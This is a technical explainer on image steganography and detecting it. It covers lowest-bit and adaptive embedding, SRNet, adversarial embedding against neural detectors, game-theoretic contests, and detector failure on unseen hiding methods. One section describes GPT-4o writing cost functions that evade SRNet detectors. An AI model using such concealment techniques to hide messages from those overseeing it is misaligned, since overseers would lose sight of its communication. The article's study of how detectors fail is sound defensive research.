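# Steganography against its detectors: why a detector trained on one hiding method often misses another

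## What is steganography, and how is a detector of it judged?

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something ordinary, such as a photograph or a piece of text, so that an onlooker does not realise it is there. Steganalysis is the practice of detecting hidden data, whether or not anyone can read it. Steganography is ancient, and Herodotus tells of a warning that reached the Greeks under the wax of a writing tablet. The scientific literature starts in 1983, when the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed the prisoners' problem.

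Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and will put them in solitary confinement if he finds a plan or any scrambled writing that might be one. They therefore have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent. According to Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, Simmons told this story to get academics to work on an arms control problem that was classified at the time. The United States and the Soviet Union planned to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report the number of missiles but not their location. Each side had to work out whether the other's equipment could smuggle out more information than the treaty allowed.

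The cover is the ordinary letter, image or other file before anything is hidden in it. The payload is the hidden data, and the stego object (a stego image or stego text) is the file that carries it. The key is a secret the two parties agreed on beforehand, and it typically determines which parts of the file hold the payload. Böhme (2010) points out in *Advanced Statistical Steganalysis* that the recipient needs the key but not the original cover. The warden must not have the cover, and a picture that anyone can download is therefore unsafe to use, because comparing it with the stego object would expose the change.

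Encryption makes a message unreadable but leaves it in plain view, and the warden punishes unreadable letters. Anderson and Petitcolas mention a British police force that enciphered its radio traffic and then found that criminals were reacting to the presence of encrypted signals nearby. Steganographers usually encrypt the payload, which turns it into random-looking bits, and then hide those bits. Watermarking uses many of the same techniques to mark ownership or trace copies. Everyone may know that a watermark is there, so an attacker succeeds by removing it, whereas the warden only has to notice that a message is hidden. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a review of hiding in text, makes the same distinction.

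Most research assumes a passive warden, who reads the traffic and decides whether to raise the alarm. An active warden may also alter the traffic. Anderson and Petitcolas recount how a censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, which drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?"

### Hiding one bit in a pixel

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of whole numbers, one for each pixel. With eight bits per pixel, the numbers run from 0 for black to 255 for white. A pixel with the value 150 is 10010110 in binary. The last digit is the lowest bit, and changing it shifts the brightness by one step, too little for anyone to see. To hide a 1 in this pixel, a sender changes its value to 151, or 10010111; to hide a 0, the sender leaves it alone, because it already ends in 0. The recipient uses the key to find the right pixels and reads their last digits. On average,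 half of the chosen pixels already end in the right digit, so hiding 1,000 bits changes only about 500 pixels.

People can't see these changes, but they disturb the image's statistics, so a detector can find them easily. JPEG files store frequency coefficients instead of pixel values, so hiding methods for JPEG alter those coefficients. Papers on these methods report the payload per non-zero coefficient.

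For uncompressed images, the usual measure of payload is bits per pixel (bpp), the number of hidden bits divided by the number of pixels. Filling every lowest bit of an eight-bit image gives 1 bpp, an eighth of the image data. An image of 512 by 512 pixels at 0.4 bpp carries about 13 kilobytes, enough for several pages of plain text. The payload can differ a good deal from the share of pixels changed. *Subsequent embedding in targeted image steganalysis* (Megías and Lerch-Hostalot, 2022) gives the example of a modern method that reaches 0.4 bpp while selecting only about 17% of the pixels, roughly half of which need a change. Efficient coding makes this possible. For any given method, though, a larger payload requires more changes, which makes the hidden data easier to detect.

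Photographs suit this purpose because they are large, people send them all the time, and they contain noise that nobody can predict. Böhme contrasts them with a very long file of the digits of π, which would be useless as a cover because the warden could recompute the digits and spot any alteration.

Without the key, the warden cannot find a message by reading an image's lowest bits, because the lowest bits of any photograph look random and so does an encrypted payload. The warden has to test instead whether the image statistically resembles unaltered images, and detectors do this with some rate of error.

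### What the warden knows

The standard assumption about what the warden knows comes from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows exactly how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Applied to steganography, Kerckhoffs's principle means assuming that the warden knows every detail of the hiding method except the key. Böhme cautions that the principle does not carry over exactly, because a steganographer also chooses the cover, and ordinary encryption involves no equivalent choice.

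This assumption is cautious for the designer of a hiding method, because a method that goes undetected by a warden who knows it should also go undetected by one who does not. But it helps the designer of a detector by supplying information that an investigator in the field is likely to lack.

Most laboratory tests give the detector this advantage, and they usually also give it knowledge of the payload size and the source of the images. The experimenter collects images from one source, hides random data in copies of them with one method at one payload size, trains the detector on part of this collection and tests it on the rest. *Steganalyzer performances in operational contexts* (2016) describes this as the usual procedure and studies what happens when the warden's assumptions are wrong. *Moving Steganography and Steganalysis from the Laboratory into the Real World*, a position paper by leading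 researchers, acknowledges that most published results, including theirs, apply "in laboratory conditions".

This habit persists even in work that aims at realism. In *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation*, Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2026) consider an analyst who has only a small, unlabelled set of images and does not know how they were processed. Yet they assume that the analyst knows the hiding method and the payload size, citing Kerckhoffs in support. This makes experimental sense, because any loss of accuracy must then come from the image processing, but it also means that their results don't measure how well the detector would handle an unfamiliar method.

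### Counting a detector's mistakes

A detector can go wrong in two ways. The false-alarm rate is the share of covers that it wrongly flags, and the miss rate is the share of stego objects that it passes as covers. Suppose that a test set holds 1,000 covers and 1,000 stego images, and that a detector gives these results:

| | Detector outputs "cover" | Detector outputs "stego" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 covers | 950 correct | 50 false alarms |
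| 1,000 stego images | 100 misses | 900 hits |

The false-alarm rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%, and the miss rate is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, is 1,850 out of 2,000, or 92.5%. Many steganalysis papers instead report the average of the two error rates at the detector's best setting. At the setting in the table, that average is 7.5%.

Another common measure is the F1 score. It combines recall, the share of stego images that the detector catches (here 90%), with precision, the share of its alarms that are right (900 out of 950, or about 95%). In terms of the table,

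F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses) = 1,800 / 1,950 ≈ 0.92.

The F1 formula leaves out correctly passed covers, so equally useless detectors can get very different scores. A detector that always outputs "cover" has no hits, no false alarms and 1,000 misses. Its accuracy is 50%, because half of the test set is covers, but its F1 is 0. A detector that always outputs "stego" also has an accuracy of 50%, but its F1 is 2,000 / 3,000, or 0.67. Tossing a coin gives an F1 of about 0.5.

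*Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of twelve hiding methods and eight detectors, uses F1 as its main measure on balanced test sets. Some detectors scored 0.01 or lower on methods absent from training. On a balanced set, a detector with an F1 of 0.01 catches at most about one stego image in a hundred and labels nearly every image a cover. Even after training on the method being tested, an older detector built on hand-crafted statistics averaged about 0.58 on images carrying hidden text, less than it would have scored by flagging every image.

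All these figures depend on a threshold. Nearly every detector computes a score for each file and flags the file only if the score is above the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more stego objects but also flags more covers. The receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, plots the share of stego objects caught against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The curve of a detector that does no better than chance follows the diagonal, while that of a good detector rises steeply towards the top left corner.

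The area under this curve, the AUC, summarizes it in one number: the probability that a randomly chosen stego object gets a higher score than a randomly chosen cover. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. (Böhme uses a rescaled version in which guessing scores 0.) The AUC is useful because it does not depend on a particular threshold, but it therefore averages over settings that nobody would use, including ones with intolerable false-alarm rates. Two detectors with similar AUCs can also have curves that cross. When false alarms must be kept rare, as in screening large volumes of traffic that contain few stego files, only the far left of the curve matters in practice.

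AUC and F1 can disagree sharply. *REALIS* (2026) compared detectors of AI-generated images, a neighbouring problem, by AUC and by a calibrated form of F1. On its "Expert" images, the detector with the highest AUC, 0.92, ranked fifth by F1, while the detector ranked second by F1 flagged 59% of the real photographs. A low F1 can therefore mean either that the detector's scores no longer separate covers from stego objects, or that they still do but the threshold is in the wrong place. The second fault is much easier to fix if there are enough labelled examples to find a better threshold.

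Each of these numbers depends on the detector as well as the hiding method. *StegGNN* (2026) introduces a neural network that hides one image inside another, and tests its output with StegExpose, an open-source detection tool. The paper treats the resulting AUC of 0.56 as a demonstration of "high undetectability", and cites an AUC of 0.51 for HiNet, an earlier network of the same kind. But when Sun and colleagues trained modern neural detectors on HiNet's output, two of the detectors reached an F1 of 1.000 on it. StegExpose tested for the wrong traces, so an AUC near 0.5 showed only that this one tool had failed.

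### Known and unknown methods

A targeted detector looks for one hiding method, often at one payload size. A universal detector should catch many methods, including ones its designers have never seen. Megías and Lerch-Hostalot define a universal detector strictly, as a classifier that would work for any steganography, but researchers usually use the word more loosely. The eight detectors in *Stego Battlefield* count as universal because their designs are not tied to one hiding method, so the same network can learn to detect any of the twelve. However, a network trained on one method may be as narrow as a targeted detector. Only a test on unfamiliar methods can establish whether a detector is universal in the strict sense.

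Such tests are either closed-set or open-set. In a closed-set test, the analyst knows every method the sender might use but not which one produced a given file. An example is training on five methods and testing on a mixture of the same five. The analyst can generate as many training examples as needed by running each method on ordinary images. In an open-set test, the sender may use a sixth method that was not used in training, so the analyst cannot generate examples of every possible method. Sun and colleagues describe a defender in roughly this position, who can practise on public hiding methods but does not know which method, key or payload the adversary has chosen.

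Method mismatch means testing a detector on a hiding method it was not trained on; some papers call it stego-source mismatch or algorithm mismatch. Cover-source mismatch means testing it on covers from a different camera, processing chain or dataset than the covers it was trained on. An analyst working on files from the internet may well face both mismatches and an unknown payload size at once, and cannot tell from a drop in accuracy alone which of these caused it.

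## How do embedding methods and detectors drive each other's design?

Steganography and steganalysis have developed largely in reaction to each other. Designers of hiding methods removed whichever trace the current detectors measured, and designers of detectors then looked for a statistic that the new methods still disturbed. In *CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography* (2018), Tang, Li and colleagues trace how detectors progressed from counts of single values to relationships between neighbouring values, then to sets of thousands of statistics, and finally to neural networks.

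### What lowest-bit replacement gives away

The earliest method overwrites the last binary digit of the chosen pixels with message bits. An even value can only stay the same or rise by one, and an odd value can only stay the same or fall by one. Each value can therefore move only within a fixed pair, such as 100 and 101, so 100 can never become 99. Pevný, Bas and Fridrich (2010), in *Steganalysis by Subtractive Pixel Adjacency Matrix*, say this asymmetry makes the method easy to detect.

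Suppose that 600 pixels of a photograph have the value 100 and 400 have the value 101. Encrypted message bits are half zeros and half ones, so if the sender fills every pixel, about 500 of these thousand pixels will end in 0 and about 500 in 1. The same levelling happens in all 128 pairs, and unaltered photographs rarely have such evenly matched counts. The chi-square test checks for it. For a pair with counts a and b, the analyst computes

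(a − b)² / (a + b).

The original counts give 200² / 1,000 = 40. After embedding, the two counts differ only by chance, and the result averages about 1. The analyst adds up the results for all pairs, and a very small total suggests that someone has filled the lowest bits. Short messages make the test less sensitive. If the sender fills a random half of the pixels, the counts move only halfway, to about 550 and 450, and the result is still about 10.

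Some early methods restored the original counts after embedding, or avoided disturbing them. A simpler remedy is lowest-bit matching, or ±1 embedding. When a pixel's lowest bit is wrong, the sender adds or subtracts 1 at random. Either change corrects the bit, so the recipient reads the message exactly as before. But a pixel with the value 100 can now become 99 as well as 101, so the closed pairs disappear. Suppose 620 pixels have the value 99, 600 have 100, 400 have 101 and 380 have 102. With a full payload, half of all pixels change, in equal numbers up and down, which leaves about 555 pixels at 100 and 445 at 101. The chi-square statistic for that pair is about 12, far more than chance would produce around an even split, so the test misses the message.

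Detectors then had to use the relationships between pixels. The noise from a camera's sensor is nearly independent from one pixel to the next, but the camera then interpolates colours, reduces noise and filters the picture, which makes the noise in neighbouring pixels dependent. Random ±1 changes disrupt this dependence, and Pevný and colleagues built a set of statistics called SPAM to detect the disruption. They subtracted each pixel from its neighbour, which removes most of the picture's content and leaves a noise residual. Then they recorded how often each difference follows another along rows, columns and diagonals.

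Working with differences also made the problem small enough to handle. There are 65,536 possible pairs of pixel values but only 511 possible differences. In about 10,700 photographs, the difference hardly depended on how bright the pixels were. Keeping only small differences left a few hundred numbers per image. A support vector machine, a classifier that finds a boundary between two groups of examples, then learned to use these numbers to separate covers from stego images. Statistics on how a difference depends on the previous two always gave a lower error than statistics that used only the previous one.

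### Choosing which pixels to change

The amount of change gives detectors their signal, so the next savings came from coding. At 0.4 bpp, an image of 256 by 256 pixels carries 0.4 × 65,536 ≈ 26,200 bits, or a little over 3 kilobytes. Plain ±1 embedding would change about 13,100 pixels to carry them, a fifth of the image. A good code needs far fewer changes, because the choice of which pixels to alter also conveys information. If a share β of the pixels changes, with up and down equally likely, the most that the sender can convey per pixel is

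H(β) = −β log₂ β − (1 − β) log₂(1 − β) + β bits.

The first two terms measure the information carried by the choice of which pixels to change, and the last term adds one bit for the direction of each change. Setting H(β) to 0.4 gives β ≈ 0.0625, the figure Butora and Fridrich use in *Detection of Diversified Stego Sources with CNNs* for ±1 embedding with an optimal code. Only about 4,100 pixels change, and each change carries more than six bits on average.

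The sender can also choose where the changes go. A change in a clear sky stands out statistically, while the same change in gravel or foliage is hard to separate from the detail around it. Content-adaptive embedding therefore assigns every pixel a cost, which is low where a change should be hard to detect, and looks for the set of changes that carries the payload at the lowest total cost. Wu and Wang (2025), in *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models*, set out the standard solution. If changing pixel i by 1 in either direction costs ρᵢ, the sender should change it with probability

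πᵢ = 2e^(−λρᵢ) / (1 + 2e^(−λρᵢ)).

The 2 is there because a change can go up or down. λ is the same for the whole image, and the sender adjusts it until the probabilities yield exactly the required payload. With λ = 1, a gravel pixel with a cost of 1 has about a 42% chance of being changed, and a sky pixel with a cost of 5 has about a 1.3% chance. By the formula for H, the gravel pixel carries about 1.4 bits on average and the sky pixel 0.12. A sender with a shorter message would raise λ, which makes all changes rarer and concentrates them further in the low-cost pixels.

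In practice, senders use syndrome-trellis codes, which come close to this optimum and let the recipient decode the message without knowing the costs. Most experiments skip the code and change pixels at random with the ideal probabilities, so they test a sender slightly better than any real one.

With the coding problem nearly solved, the methods differ mainly in how they set the costs.

- HUGO makes a pixel expensive if changing it would disturb statistics of the SPAM type. Pevný and Bas, who had helped to devise SPAM, designed HUGO with Tomáš Filler, whose dissertation recalls that they built it for a public contest called Break Our Steganographic System. According to Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Embedding*, the aim was to hide messages seven times longer than ±1 embedding could at the same detectability.
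- WOW runs three directional filters over the image and makes a pixel expensive if its surroundings are predictable in any of the three directions. A clean edge is therefore a bad hiding place: the brightness jumps across it but is easy to predict along it.
- S-UNIWARD uses the same filters and measures how much a change would alter their output in relative terms. It has a version for JPEG files, J-UNIWARD.
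- HILL finds detail with one filter and then smooths the result with two others, which spreads low costs across whole textured areas.
- MiPOD works from a statistical model of the image and tries to minimise detectability directly. Bernard, Bas and colleagues (2022), in *Backpack*, count it among the few exceptions in a field where designers have mostly relied on rules of thumb.

### Rich models and SRNet

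HUGO protects one kind of statistic, based on the differences between neighbouring pixels. Detector designers responded by measuring many other kinds. The Spatial Rich Model applies many filters that each predict a pixel from its neighbours in a different way, and subtracts each prediction from the pixel's actual value to get a residual. It then counts how often particular combinations of neighbouring residuals occur. Shi, Tondi and colleagues (2019) report in *CNN-based Steganalysis and Parametric Adversarial Embedding* that this produces tens of thousands of numbers per image. Support vector machines work poorly with so many inputs, so analysts usually train an ensemble of simple linear classifiers and combine their votes.

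Later detectors exploit the way adaptive embedding chooses pixels. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the warden knows the cost function, and because embedding hardly alters the image, the warden can estimate from the stego image where changes are likely. Detectors such as maxSRM give those regions more weight. A sender who uses only the noisiest pixels therefore shows the warden where to look. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Schöttle and Böhme that adaptive embedding can be less secure than embedding at random positions if the warden can recompute the adaptive rule.

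Convolutional neural networks gradually replaced hand-made filters with learned ones. The first networks, from around 2015, still applied filters from the rich models as a first step or used them as starting values for training. SRNet, published in 2018, learns every filter from random starting values. Fridrich, one of its designers, describes its structure in a paper with Butora.

SRNet takes a greyscale tile of 256 by 256 pixels. Each convolutional layer slides 3-by-3 grids of learned weights over its input and produces maps that show where a pattern occurs. The first eight of these layers work at full resolution and in effect extract noise residuals. This is unusual, because networks that recognise objects start shrinking the image early by averaging neighbouring values. Averaging preserves the image's content but suppresses the noise-like traces of embedding, because a +1 next to a −1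 cancels out.

SRNet starts shrinking its feature maps only at the output of the eighth layer. Four successive layers each halve the width and height, reducing the maps from 256 by 256 to 16 by 16. The final convolutional layer produces 512 maps. The network averages each map to a single number, and a last layer converts the 512 numbers into a probability that the image is a stego image. Shortcut connections between layers make such a deep network trainable. Each training batch pairs covers with their own stego versions, so the images in a pair differ only by the embedding.

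Wu and Wang tested how well detection works when the analyst knows the hiding method, training a separate SRNet for each method and payload. At 0.4 bits per pixel, the average of the false-alarm and miss rates was 10.5% for WOW, 11.4% for S-UNIWARD and 15.7% for HILL. At 0.1 bits per pixel, it was 26%, 32% and 34%. A sender who hides little in each image is therefore still fairly safe from an analyst who knows everything but the key.

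### Embedding aimed at a particular detector

Neural detectors also gave senders a new way to evade detection, because small, deliberate changes to an input can make a network misclassify it. Researchers call an input changed in this way an adversarial example. A sender with a copy of the detector can compute its gradient, which shows whether raising each pixel's value would push the output towards "cover" or "stego". But altering a finished stego image to push the output towards "cover" would scramble the message.

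Tang and colleagues solved this by adjusting J-UNIWARD's costs for changing JPEG coefficients. They halved the cost of each change that pushed the detector's output towards "cover" and doubled the cost of the opposite change. The usual code then embedded the message, and most of its changes pushed the output towards "cover". To adjust the costs of as few coefficients as possible, they started with none and added a tenth at a time until the detector classified the image as cover.

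Tang and colleagues targeted XuNet, which predates SRNet and has versions for pixels and for JPEG files. At 0.4 bits per non-zero coefficient, it missed 18.7% of ordinary J-UNIWARD images and 99.6% of the adversarial ones. They then retrained it on 150,000 covers and their adversarial stego versions. The retrained network missed 24.2% of adversarial images and raised false alarms on 27.4% of covers, for an average error of 25.8%. A network trained in the same way on ordinary J-UNIWARD had an average error of 18.7%. After retraining, the sender could still hide roughly another 0.1 bits per coefficient at the same risk of detection, a much smaller advantage than against the original network.

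The exchange ran for five rounds. In each round, the sender targeted a detector trained on the previous round's images, and the analyst then trained a detector on the new images.

| Round | Misses before retraining | Misses after retraining | Average error after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 24.2% | 25.8% |
| 2 | 98.3% | 26.2% | 26.3% |
| 3 | 97.6% | 26.1% | 25.3% |
| 4 | 98.3% | 23.8% | 23.8% |
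| 5 | 99.0% | 22.9% | 23.2% |

The sender could defeat the old detector every time, but the gains did not accumulate. After five rounds, the retrained detector did slightly better than it had after the first. The sender also had to limit the adjustment, because exploiting one detector more heavily leaves a clearer trace for the next. When Tang and colleagues applied the adjustment to a fixed half of the coefficients in every image, the retrained detector's average error returned to 18.7%, and the sender lost its advantage.

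A sender can also run this kind of contest privately before sending anything. *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018*, a survey from 2019, describes a simulation in which one program acts as the sender and produces a cost map, while another acts as the warden and tries to detect the result. This simulation can use a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. In ASDL-GAN, one network outputs a change probability for every pixel, and a detector network provides feedback. *Steganography using a 3 player game* (2019) lists this approach as one of four ways to use such contests in steganography. The others are adversarial embedding, synthesizing new images without a cover, and training a third network to extract the message.

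Bernard and colleagues demonstrate the weakness of adapting an embedding method to only the latest detector. After each round of adversarial embedding, they tested the new stego images on the detectors from all earlier rounds. The newest detector missed the images, but the older ones caught them again, so the sender made no lasting progress.

Min-max schemes are meant to stop this. The sender keeps every detector from every round and judges each new stego image by the detector that best detects it. *Explicit Optimization of min max Steganographic Game*, which introduced the approach, raised XuNet's error on J-UNIWARD images from 7.1% to 20.7% in eight rounds, but its adversarial embedding could attack only one detector at a time. Backpack, by Bernard and colleagues, adjusts the embedding costs step by step against all the detectors. This was difficult mainly because embedding changes are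 whole numbers (−1, 0 or +1), so a detector's output does not vary smoothly with the costs and has no useful gradient. Backpack replaces the whole numbers with smooth approximations that gradually move closer to them.

Bernard and colleagues used only XuNet detectors in the private contest, then tested other detectors on the result. DCTR and GFR are sets of hand-crafted statistics for JPEG files. The table gives average errors at 0.4 bits per non-zero coefficient, where 50% is no better than guessing.

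| Embedding | XuNet | SRNet | DCTR | GFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-UNIWARD | 7.5% | 6.0% | 16.2% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial embedding, seven rounds | 22.0% | 10.7% | 26.7% | 25.8% |
| Backpack, seven rounds | 47.6% | 15.6% | 32.9% | 31.5% |

Even a XuNet freshly trained on Backpack's output was close to guessing, which is a much stronger result than the 99.6% miss rate of an outdated detector. SRNet still classified about 84% of the images correctly. XuNet's gradient reflects only the traces XuNet responds to, so it could not guide the optimisation away from other traces, and SRNet evidently detected some of them. Backpack still gave some protection against SRNet, whose error was more than double its error on J-UNIWARD.

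The natural remedy is to develop the embedding method against more kinds of detector. Bernard and colleagues did this with XuNet, SRNet and EfficientNet, a network first developed for recognising objects. By the third round of this process, optimising the embedding costs for one image took about 16 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor.

### Cost functions written by a language model

Wu and Wang tried to automate the design with fewer resources. They gave GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, the code for an existing cost function and asked it to write a better one. They did this separately for three cost functions, WOW, HILL and S-UNIWARD. The model generated four variants at a time, and they used the best ones as starting points for further requests.

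Their procedure reflects the lesson about outdated detectors. A panel of pretrained SRNets gave every working program a quick score. At regular intervals, the system trained a new SRNet on images made with the promising programs and used it to rescore them. When a program did well against the panel but badly against a detector trained on its output, the system added the new detector to the panel so that later programs could not succeed by the same trick.

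The final functions raised the average error of a retrained SRNet at every payload from 0.1 to 0.4 bpp. At 0.4 bpp, the error rose from 10.53% to 13.85% for WOW, from 11.39% to 12.45% for S-UNIWARD and from 15.74% to 16.54% for HILL. These gains are small, and the improved WOW and S-UNIWARD are still easier to detect than the original HILL, the best of the three human designs. Only the new HILL beats it, by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points. GPT-4o achieved this with a modest change, replacing HILL's last averaging filter with a larger, bell-shaped one.

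The search used SRNet both to select the winning programs and to measure these error rates, and the Backpack results are a reason to test with other detectors too. On the other hand, GPT-4o is far weaker than current models, and the search needed no new theory of images. A similar search today would probably find larger improvements, and defenders should expect new cost functions to become easy to produce.

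### The contest as a game

The outcome of these experiments depends heavily on which side moves last. Before the detector is retrained, the sender has seen it, but the analyst has not seen the new embedding. After retraining, the analyst has seen the embedding, but the sender has not seen the new detector. Game theory can remove the advantage of moving last by having both sides choose without knowing the other's choice.

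Shi and colleagues set up such a game around the share of pixels that the sender adjusts adversarially. They used S-UNIWARD at 0.4 bpp and XuNet as the detector. The sender picks a share between 0, which is ordinary S-UNIWARD, and 100%. The analyst has to guess the share and train a detector on it. Some of the miss rates show the problem that both sides face:

| Sender's choice | Detector trained on 0% | Detector trained on 5% | Detector trained on 50% |
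|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary S-UNIWARD) | 24.0% | 29.8% | 100.0% |
| 50% | 99.3% | 48.1% | 0.3% |

Strong adversarial embedding almost always evades a detector trained on ordinary images, and a detector trained on adversarial embedding catches almost every case. But the second detector misses 100.0% of ordinary S-UNIWARD images, even though the hiding method, payload and image source are the same and only one setting has changed.

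Neither side can safely make the same choice every time, so both need to randomise. If the analyst always used the detector trained on 50%, the sender would go back to ordinary S-UNIWARD, and the analyst would then want to switch too. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, and every finite game has at least one such equilibrium if the players may randomise. The two sides' aims are not exactly opposite, because the sender cares only about misses while the analyst also wants to avoid false alarms. But the embedding does not affect how the detector treats covers, so the game has the same equilibria as one in which the sender tries to maximise the analyst's average error. A computer can solve that version with standard methods.

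At the equilibrium, the sender uses ordinary S-UNIWARD for about 77% of the images and adjusts 90% of the pixels in the rest. The analyst switches between detectors trained on images with 5% and 6% of the pixels adjusted, which are mediocre against every embedding choice but never terrible. The average error is 29.0%, or 30.8% with a coarser set of choices, compared with 20.9% when neither side uses adversarial embedding. Having the option of adversarial embedding therefore raises the average error by eight to ten percentage points, which is a fairer estimate of its benefit to the sender than its near-total success against an unprepared detector.

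The analyst may do better than the equilibrium by training one detector on a mixture of settings. When Shi and colleagues trained on the mixture from the coarser game, the error fell from 30.8% to 20.7%, about the level without adversarial embedding. In the finer game, it fell only from 29.0% to 28.8%. The sender kept the old strategy in both cases, and they leave open what would happen if the sender adapted.

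A game like this also assumes that both players know all the available choices and how well each detector does against each embedding, and that the sender knows the architecture and training set of the detector under attack. Real opponents know less, which hurts both of them.

The sender's difficulty is getting access to the detector. Tang and colleagues also tested their adversarial images on detectors built on GFR and DCTR, which the sender had not targeted and the analyst had not retrained. The average error rose from 18.1% to 58.5% for XuNet, the targeted detector, but only from 30.4% to 35.3% for GFR and from 36.2% to 38.1% for DCTR. An analyst who keeps the detector private, or runs several different kinds, removes most of the sender's gain.

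The analyst's difficulty is getting examples of the embedding. The sender cannot take back an image once it is out, and an analyst who has stored it can test it again years later with a better detector. But in these experiments, each recovery after retraining depended on many thousands of stego images made with the sender's own method. An analyst who has never seen the method cannot make those images, and so has only the detector as it was before retraining.

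## How much worse do detectors do on a method they were not trained on?

The loss in detection ranges from a few percentage points to nearly total. A detector trained on one hiding method often works reasonably well on a closely related one, but it may mistake almost every stego image from an unrelated method for a cover. The published figures come from different kinds of test, and several are weaker evidence than they appear.

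### Classical methods at one payload size

In 2019, Butora and Fridrich studied detection when the analyst does not know which hiding method the sender uses. They trained the detector SRNet on 14,000 covers and their stego versions, drawn from BOSSbase and BOWS2, two standard research collections of 10,000 greyscale photographs each. They tested it on 5,000 other BOSSbase covers and their stego versions. All images were 256 by 256 pixels and all payloads were 0.4 bits per pixel, so the hiding method was the main difference between training and testing.

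The study covered seven methods. Five were the content-adaptive methods from the previous section (HUGO, WOW, S-UNIWARD, HILL and MiPOD). The other two were plain ±1 embedding, which ignores the image's content, and edge-adaptive embedding, an older method that favours edges.

Their best detector was a multi-class network that assigns each image either to the cover class or to one of the hiding methods it has learned. Any answer other than "cover" counts as an alarm, so a stego image assigned to the wrong method still counts as caught. One version was trained on five methods and another on all seven. The first row below gives the false-alarm rate, and the other rows give miss rates.

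| Test images | Trained on five methods | Trained on all seven |
|---|---|---|
| Covers (false alarms) | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| ±1 embedding | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| WOW | 15.2% | 14.0% |
| S-UNIWARD | 17.2% | 15.6% |
| HILL | 26.3% | 25.4% |
| MiPOD | 27.1% | 25.6% |
| Edge-adaptive | 31.3% (unseen) | 8.3% |
| HUGO | 67.4% (unseen) | 20.2% |

The network missed two thirds of the HUGO images when its training set contained none, and a fifth when HUGO images were included, at almost the same false-alarm rate. For edge-adaptive embedding, the miss rate fell from 31% to 8%.

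HUGO is easier to detect than HILL or MiPOD when a network is trained on only one method. At the false-alarm rate in the right-hand column, a network trained only on HUGO would miss about 17% of HUGO images, while networks trained only on HILL or only on MiPOD would miss about 24% and 25% of theirs. Yet the five-method network missed HUGO more than twice as often as it missed either HILL or MiPOD.

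Accuracy drops much less when the analyst knows the possible methods but not which one was used. The seven-method network missed between 0.8 and 5.7 percentage points more stego images than detectors dedicated to a single method. This network, an SRNet, did not converge from random starting weights until Butora and Fridrich doubled the number of images in each training batch. An older design, a linear classifier using Spatial Rich Model statistics, did far worse. After training on all seven methods, it missed 59% of HILL images and 39% of HUGO images at a false-alarm rate of 11%. An SRNet that only had to choose between "cover" and "stego" missed 27% and 22%.

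This two-way SRNet also failed on unfamiliar methods, so the multi-class design alone does not explain the problem. After training on five other methods, the two-way network missed 22% of edge-adaptive images and 56% of HUGO images. These miss rates were lower than the multi-class network's, but its false-alarm rate was 11.5%, about twice as high. At that false-alarm rate, dedicated detectors would have missed under 1% of the edge-adaptive images and about 12% of the HUGO images.

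The loss was much smaller, and the detectors were still usable, when the training set included methods similar to the unseen one. Butora and Fridrich trained multi-class networks on three of the four methods HILL, WOW, S-UNIWARD and MiPOD and tested them on the fourth. A network that had not seen HILL missed 33.1% of HILL images, compared with 25.3% for a network trained on all four methods. The miss rate rose from 25.1% to 31.8% for MiPOD, from 15.1% to 22.3% for S-UNIWARD and from 13.3% to 15.0% for WOW. The S-UNIWARD and WOW figures slightly understate the loss, because the networks that had not seen those methods also had false-alarm rates about one percentage point higher.

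None of these networks had trained on ±1 embedding, which is by far the easiest of the methods to detect. A network dedicated to it misses less than 1% of ±1 images. The networks trained only on adaptive methods missed 28% when the training set lacked HILL, 43% when it held all four adaptive methods and 72% when it lacked S-UNIWARD. An analyst would have had no obvious reason to expect such a difference, since none of the training sets contained anything like ±1 embedding. Adding ±1 images to the training set reduced the miss rate to 3.6%.

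### Training on one method at a time

Singh, Sur and Mitra (2021) ran a simpler version of the test in *Multi-Contextual Design of Convolutional Neural Network for Steganalysis*. They used the same two image collections and payload, but trained their own network, M-CNet, on one hiding method and tested it on each of four.

The error reported for each pairing is the lowest average of the false-alarm and miss rates that any threshold could give. This is a best-case figure, because an analyst facing an unknown method could not find that threshold without labelled examples of the method. It is useful because the best threshold corrects for any overall shift up or down in the detector's scores. Any extra error must therefore come from scores that no longer separate covers from stego images as well as before.

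| Trained on | Tested on WOW | Tested on S-UNIWARD | Tested on HILL | Tested on MiPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOW | 7.6% | 14.8% | 33.0% | 28.5% |
| S-UNIWARD | 10.8% | 9.1% | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| HILL | 16.3% | 27.6% | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| MiPOD | 14.1% | 15.8% | 18.1% | 14.4% |

A detector trained on WOW had an error rate of 33.0% on HILL, compared with 13.9% for a detector trained on HILL. Guessing gives 50%, so the change of method removed more than half of the detector's advantage over guessing, even at the best threshold. Detectors transferred much better between WOW and S-UNIWARD, which use the same directional filters. A detector trained on S-UNIWARD had an error rate of 10.8% on WOW, about three percentage points higher than a detector trained on WOW.

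Singh and colleagues point out that training on WOW, which is easy to detect, and testing on MiPOD, which is hard, gave worse results than the reverse. Some of that difference arises because error is higher on MiPOD even for a detector trained on it. But a difference remains when each detector is compared with one trained on the method being tested. Training on WOW added 14 percentage points to the error on MiPOD, while training on MiPOD added 6.5 points to the error on WOW.

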